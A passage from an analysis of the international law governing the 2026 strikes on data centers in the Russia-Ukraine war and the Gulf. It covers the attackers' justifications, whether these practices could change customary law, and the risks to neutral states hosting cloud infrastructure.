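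Ukraine's prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, responded that all infrastructure was at risk until the war ended, and that the authorities were working to protect facilities and had to prepare for the worst. In the remarks Meduza quotes, he neither denied that the army used the sites nor argued that they were civilian. The Gulf governments had been similarly reticent about Amazon, and his omission proves little because Ukraine was under daily bombardment.

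### Ukrainian strikes on Russian data centers

Ukraine began hitting Russian data centers in October. Its main target was Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, whose services include a search engine and a cloud platform. On 8 October drones set fire to Yandex's site at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. The next day Yandex reported that a second attack had disabled part of its site in the Kaluga region. On 11 October it announced that a third site had shut down completely, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Yandex Says Data Center in Vladimir Shut Down After Drone Attack* (2026).

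The known users of Sasovo were overwhelmingly civilian. Meduza reports problems at Yandex's mail and document services, the classified-ads site Avito, the mobile operator MegaFon, T-Bank and Russian Railways. Antoniuk reports in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026) that nobody was hurt and that connectivity on Yandex's network fell to about 70 percent of normal. Yandex moved work to other sites but warned customers that they might not be able to create new cloud resources. Amazon's customers similarly could not start new machines in the UAE.

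Here too, an attacker planning the third strike should have expected greater civilian losses than one planning the first. Yandex has five data centers, and Meduza reports that it copies files in its cloud storage to four availability zones. If those zones are in four of the five buildings, serious damage to three buildings could leave some files with only one intact copy. Businesses that rented virtual machines had less protection because they were responsible for their own backups.

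Two of Yandex's three supercomputers are at Sasovo, where the company uses them to train AI models. *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities*, a Euronews report of 23 October 2026, presents the wider campaign as a setback for Russian AI. That would be a legal ground for attack only if the Russian army was using the models, or was about to, and losing them would weaken it. The argument based on Russian Railways is more promising, because the company moves troops and equipment as well as passengers. But a failure in the system that schedules military trains would affect the army far more than a problem with the railway's website, and the reports do not indicate which of the railway's systems depended on Sasovo.

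Ukraine publicly explained its strikes on Yandex data centers mostly as retaliation. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that Kyiv described them as retaliation for Russian strikes on similar targets. *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that President Zelensky did not claim responsibility but said that Ukraine always responds "in mirror-like fashion". Andriy Kovalenko, a former head of Ukraine's state center against disinformation, wrote that "two can play that game".

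Retaliation fails as a legal argument. Russia and Ukraine, unlike Iran, are parties to Additional Protocol I, and Article 52(1) forbids reprisals against civilian objects. If the Yandex sites were civilian, Russia's earlier strikes gave Ukraine no right to bomb them. Zelensky's remark can also be read more generously, to mean that Ukraine would apply Russia's standard and attack data centers that support the enemy's forces. That policy would be lawful, but Ukraine would need evidence that each Yandex building provided such support, and Russia needs the same kind of evidence for each building in Kyiv.

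The announcement of the Kaluga strike shows how hard it can be to find a state's legal position. Fire Point, the private company that makes the drones, announced the strike and described the site as Yandex's largest, with a capacity of 63 megawatts. Ukraine's General Staff announced other strikes the same day, on a missile launch institute, a missile disposal center and a plant that makes cruise missile fuel. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) attributes the two announcements separately. The data center's size might explain why it was worth hitting, but it does not show that an army was using it, and a manufacturer's post does not establish what Ukraine believes the law to be.

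Ukraine had been more specific in July, when Zelensky said that the Wildberries warehouses supplied parts for drones. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* points out that a cyber operation announced as part of the same campaign disrupted the retailer's payments and customer service, which had nothing to do with drone parts. It concludes that the campaign targeted the company as a whole. Three attacks on Yandex in four days suggest that it may also have been targeted as a company, but they do not prove it, since one company may own several buildings that an army uses.

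LB.ua's *Удари по російських дата-центрах* ("Strikes on Russian data centers", 2026) reports that the October attacks hit facilities of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, as well as Yandex, and disrupted payments and deliveries. DCD's *Russian finance ministry data center struck by Ukrainian forces* describes a strike on a government data center that apparently handles taxes. Taxes fund Russia's war, but even the disputed American view that war-sustaining objects are lawful targets requires a closer link to military operations than tax revenue provides.

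*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026), published on 29 October, is the most thorough legal study of both campaigns and examines four international legal questions that the attacks raise. *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России* (Koleda, 2026), an article on a partisan Russian news site, attributes to Milanovic and Schmitt the view that Ukraine's strikes may violate the law because Ukraine has not shown that the sites had military uses. That view would fit Schmitt's earlier writing. But the study examines both states' justifications, and Koleda's headline and opening mention only Ukraine's, so her article is a poor guide to the study's overall verdict.

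### Military use, retaliation and economic pressure

The attackers' reasons overlap, although they did not all claim the same thing.

| Attacks | Claim of military use | Other reasons, stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Iran on Amazon | Support for enemy military and intelligence work; no unit or program named | Stated: revenge for assassinations and strikes on Iran |
| US or Israeli forces on Tehran sites | None quoted by Moffet and Travers | Inferred: response to the Amazon strikes |
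| Russia on Ukrainian sites | Intelligence processing and internet service for Ukraine's forces; several sites named | Inferred: weakening the economy |
| Ukraine on Russian sites | No evidence shown, according to Koleda's account of Milanovic and Schmitt | Stated: retaliation. Inferred: weakening the economy |

Russia most consistently justified its attacks by claiming that the data centers had military uses, while Iran combined that claim with revenge. Iran's lists of American firms, and perhaps Ukraine's choice of targets, reflect company ties, but governments rarely offered those ties as a sufficient reason to attack. Economic pressure is mostly a motive that observers infer. Benson describes the Yandex strikes as part of a Ukrainian effort to undermine Russia's economy, and an IRGC general threatened every economic center in the Gulf region. Euromaidan Press' *Russia and Ukraine justify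 their strikes the same way* reports that Zelensky came close to stating such an aim in June, when he announced a 40-day operation to press Russia to end the war. That period ended in early August, about two months before the first Yandex strike, so the announcement is weak evidence of why Ukraine chose data centers.

The idea that data centers are immune as a class has little support. SMEX thinks they should not be lawful targets. Moffet and Travers write that attacking them is generally prohibited, but accept that military use can turn one into a target. The governments whose sites were hit did not claim such immunity in the statements described here. Treaties give special protection to some kinds of object, including hospitals, dams and nuclear power stations, but no treaty gives it to data centers.

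### Whether a few months of strikes can change custom

The International Court of Justice held in 1969, in a dispute over the North Sea continental shelf, that the state practice behind a customary rule must be "extensive and virtually uniform" and include the states whose interests are specially affected. It added that a short period does not necessarily prevent a rule from forming. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but set no minimum number of states or years.

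The strikes of 2026 fall far short of this. Even if the attributions in Tehran are right, only five of the 193 United Nations member states carried out the strikes, and all five were at war. The specially affected states arguably include those that host the most data centers. Moffet and Travers put the world total at over 12,000, with 45 percent in the United States. American views would therefore carry particular weight, but they are mixed. Under the Pentagon's manual, commanders are to presume that objects are protected, while on 2 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "stupid rules of engagement". The manual is better evidence of what the United States accepts as law, because rules of engagement are orders that often restrict soldiers more than the law does.

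The attackers' justifications also limit how much their attacks can change the law. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a state confirms a rule when it defends apparently unlawful conduct by relying on an exception or justification within that rule, even if the defense fails on the facts. Russia's claim that Ukrainian data centers process military intelligence confirms the existing rule, because it assumes that a data center without such a role could not lawfully be attacked. If more states bombed data centers and made similar claims, they would strengthen that rule, even if many of them were lying. A new rule would become more likely if states openly claimed a right to destroy civilian data centers and other states accepted it.

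Other governments' silence about these attacks does not yet show that they accept them as lawful. The International Law Commission treats silence as evidence of acceptance only when a state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Most governments cannot know what ran inside a building in Kyiv or Sasovo, which makes it hard for them to judge an attack on it. Many responded to Iran's campaign by co-sponsoring the Security Council's March resolution, but it did not mention data centers. A custom allowing attacks on civilian data centers would also be harder to establish because it would contradict Additional Protocol I, which has more than 170 parties.

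A more likely change is that governments keep the wording of the rule but become less demanding about what counts as an effective contribution or how much evidence an attacker needs. O'Brien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects the Yandex attacks to influence what people regard as a legitimate strategic target. He is a historian of strategy, and his forecast is about how wars are fought, which can change well before the law does. Practice can also lead to a stricter rule, as the widespread bombing of cities in the Second World War eventually did.

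### The risk to neutral states

Amazon's Gulf sites were in countries that said they were staying out of the war. If UNIDIR is right about computing spread across neutral states, later attacks could happen much farther from the fighting. Moffet and Travers share this concern and add that private companies may end up deciding a conflict's borders.

Armies already have reasons to keep their data abroad, as Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly did in the Netherlands. In 2023, Ukraine allowed parts of Delta, its military's battlefield information system, to run on cloud servers outside the country, where Russian missiles were less likely to reach them. When this works, an enemy gains less by bombing data centers in the country it is fighting and is more tempted to bomb those abroad.

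Under the law of neutrality set out in a Hague convention of 1907, a neutral state need not stop warring states from using telegraph and telephone cables on its territory, provided that it treats both sides alike. A neutral government could argue that a cloud region is the modern equivalent of those cables. The comparison works well for a data center that only relays messages, but it is much less convincing for one used to store an army's intelligence and select targets from it, because telegraph cables did neither.

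If an army ran targeting software in a commercial data center in a neutral country, the enemy would first have to ask the neutral government to end the military use, even if the building met the definition of a military objective. Many lawyers would accept a strike only if the request failed and the threat was serious. The attacker would still have to count the harm to the neutral country's hospitals and banks.

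This procedure assumes that the neutral government can find the software. Cloud companies can move a workload between countries in minutes, perhaps without either government noticing. An enemy that traced the software to one country might find it in another days later, and would then have a complaint against a second neutral state. Some of the states at risk are building more capacity. In October a UN adviser argued in Euronews' *Why are data centres becoming military targets?* (2026) that Europe should slow down its "AI factories", the supercomputing sites it is building for AI. UNIDIR is also concerned about existing data centers, including those in countries that do not know which armies are using them.
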